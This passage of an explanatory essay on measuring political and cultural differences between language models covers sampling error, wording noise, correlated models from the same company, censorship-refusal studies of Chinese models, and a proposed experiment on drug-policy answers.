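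Measuring the part of the difference that arises in post-training takes even more answers, because it depends on four percentages (both models, before and after post-training). With 770 answers per percentage, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point effect in the example. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,540 answers per percentage.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, which they won't be if the researcher repeats one sentence. Repeating a sentence 770 times gives a precise measure of how a model reacts to that sentence, when the aim is to learn its view of the policy. Suppose, as another invented example, that rewording the question typically moves a model's support up or down by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), and moves the two models independently. The same 770 answers per model then give very different margins:

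| How the researcher collects the answers | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 770 wordings, once each | 5 points |
| 10 wordings, 77 times each | 10 points |
| 1 wording, 770 times | 28 points |

Giving both models the same wordings helps if they react to those wordings in the same way. But in the study of 11 models and 16 languages, shared reactions explained at most 45% of the variation within a cell, so using the same wordings would solve only part of the problem.

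Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the noise from repeats and from wording separately. They gave 12 models ten questions about values, such as how justifiable abortion is. Each model answered each question ten times with the same instructions and once with each of 30 variants, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. The researchers then calculated

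Noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across variants) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored. In those cases, a single answer can't reliably show how a model differs from the others. An average over many wordings still might, because averaging reduces the noise. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries.

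Paraphrases also have to be about the same policy. "Should possession be decriminalised?" and "Should police stop confiscating drugs?" are similar questions about different policies, and a person could easily support the first policy but oppose the second. Even a small change in wording can affect reliability. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median noise-to-signal ratio for that question was 1.45 instead of 0.95.

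Adding models doesn't help as much as it seems to if they come from the same few companies. Two models from one company may share training text, raters and rules, so a single company's habit can appear in the results several times. The ten American models that Haslett and colleagues tested came from only four companies. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a group is worth:

Effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

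If two companies each supply five models, and the correlation between models from the same company is 0.8, the ten models provide only about as much evidence as 2.4 independent ones. That figure could be lower if one company trained its models on the other's outputs.

Using one model per company avoids the repetition but leaves few cases. Guey and colleagues compared five Chinese models with five American ones, and every Chinese model scored closer to the pro-China end than every American model. There are 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, so chance would produce complete separation in either direction 0.8% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't show which of the many things that Chinese companies have in common caused the gap.

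### Why studies rank the factors differently

Some studies find that the prompt language matters far more than the developer, and others find the reverse. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics and counted refusals. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. Switching a model between English and Chinese changed its refusal rate much less than the gap between these two groups.

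Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found effects of similar size for language and developer country. They asked nine models that can interpret images about politically sensitive subjects, and recorded how often the answers advanced the Chinese government's account. This table sets their results beside the others:

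| Study | Outcome | Effect of developer or model | Effect of prompt language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Slant of neutral passages on 14 topics | 12% of systematic variance | 62% of systematic variance |
| Haslett and colleagues | Similarity to survey respondents | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| Guey and colleagues | Side taken in US–China disputes | 9.1% of total variance | 8.8% of total variance |
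| Yang and colleagues | Answers that advance the government's account | 4.0% for other models, 12.9% for Chinese ones | 5.9% in English, 16.0% in Chinese |
| Pan and Xu | Refusals on Chinese politics | Larger | Smaller |

The choice of topic explains part of the disagreement. In the study by Guey and colleagues, the average gap between American and Chinese models was 0.14 on the role of the dollar and 1.50 on Taiwan. A study limited to Taiwan would have ranked the developer's country much higher as a cause.

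A study's conclusion also depends on which outcome it measures. Yang and colleagues tested four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Between the first and the last, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers that advanced the government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. Someone who counted only refusals would think the restrictions had loosened. A study of drug policy could make the same mistake if a company replaced refusals about legalisation with fluent arguments for prohibition.

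Which models a study includes also affects how much variance it attributes to differences between models. If a fixed gap separates Chinese models from all the others, and f is the Chinese share of the models, the gap produces a variance of f × (1 − f) × gap². Five of the 11 models in Guey and colleagues' study were Chinese, compared with two of 11 in Amayuelas and colleagues' study, so the same gap would produce about 40% less variance in the second study.

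The percentages don't all have the same denominator. Language, alone or combined with topic, explained a similar share of the total variance in both studies, 7.4% for Amayuelas and colleagues and 11.3% for Guey and colleagues. As shares of systematic variance, these are 62% and about 15%. Amayuelas and colleagues counted only 12% of their variance as systematic because the prompts within a cell differed in content. Guey and colleagues counted 76% because they repeated the same question with different opening and closing phrases.

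*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in how closely models matched them as 15 social characteristics did, including education, income and religion. But how much each explained relative to the other changed with the questions included. A percentage from any of these studies is therefore a poor guide to how much language or country would matter for drug policy.

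### Ruling out causes by comparing questions

Pan and Xu also tried to narrow down the causes of the refusals. If Chinese models refused more often because of weaker technology or different customers, they should also refuse more on uncontroversial questions. On 30 less sensitive topics, the gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much smaller. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern, with a gap of 12.5 percentage points on sensitive images and 3.2 on the rest.

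This is fairly strong evidence against a general cause such as technical quality, but much weaker evidence against training data as the cause. Censorship also removes sensitive subjects from Chinese websites, so gaps in the training text could lead models to refuse the same questions. Pan and Xu reply that an effect of Chinese text should show up mainly in Chinese, whereas switching languages made a fairly small difference. But models carry some of what they learn from one language into another, and companies can post-train in Chinese as well, so comparing languages can't fully separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

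The one Chinese model in the study that predated China's 2023 rules refused 10% of the questions in Chinese, while the three later ones refused between 32% and 60%. Regulation could explain the difference, but a single early model can't establish that, and Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

### A study that could separate the causes

A study of drug policy could begin by testing every combination of the factors. It might use two models from each of three American and three Chinese companies, in English, Chinese and Spanish, with questions that name Canada, Japan, Uruguay or no country. That makes 144 combinations. Software could build 770 wordings for each from 11 openings, ten phrasings of the policy and seven answer formats, for a total of 110,880 answers per policy. That is far fewer than the 516,240 that Weeber and colleagues collected for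 each model and language. Because the wordings would share parts, the margins of error would be somewhat wider than 5 points.

Each language would need at least two independent translations. Asking about several countries that share a language would also help, as *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does with Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Spanish is a good choice for drug policy because Uruguay has a legal market for recreational cannabis and Argentina doesn't.

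Some models tend to agree with any statement they are given, so half the wordings should state the opposite policy. Guey and colleagues paired each statement with its reverse and found that Mistral Small agreed more than any other model. It agreed with the reversed statements too, so its average position was close to neutral. Without them, such a model would appear to favour whichever policy the questionnaire proposed, whether decriminalisation or prohibition.

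The researchers would then ask the same questions of open models whose base versions, intermediate versions and training text are public. For base models, they would also need to record how much probability each one assigns to the permitted answers, and discard scores like the one for Mistral's base model.

As a last step, researchers could retrain copies of a base model, some on Japanese text that condemns cannabis and others on Japanese text that covers the same subjects with balanced views. Half of each group would then receive ordinary post-training, and the other half would receive post-training that rewards neutral replies about drugs. If the two texts led to different answers after ordinary post-training but not after the neutral kind, the text would have created a cultural prior, and post-training would have determined whether it affected the answers.

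| Contrast | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| One model, two languages, several translations | The effect of language beyond any one translation |
| One language, several named countries | The effect of naming a country, including both facts and associations |
| Companies in one country and companies in another | Whether countries differ by more than companies within a country do |
| The same question with and without a summary of the law | The effect of missing or outdated legal knowledge |
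| A base model and its post-trained version | The total change during post-training |
| Successive versions saved during post-training | The stage at which the change appears |
| Copies trained on different text | The effect of that text on that model |
| Copies with the same text and different post-training | The effect of that post-training, and whether it hides what the text taught |

Retraining an open model shows what effect a cause can have, but that may not be what happened in GPT or Qwen. Developers could get much closer to explaining differences in their own models, because they have the base models, the versions saved during training and the training text. Without any new training, they could ask each saved version the same cannabis questions in English and Chinese to see when a difference first appeared.
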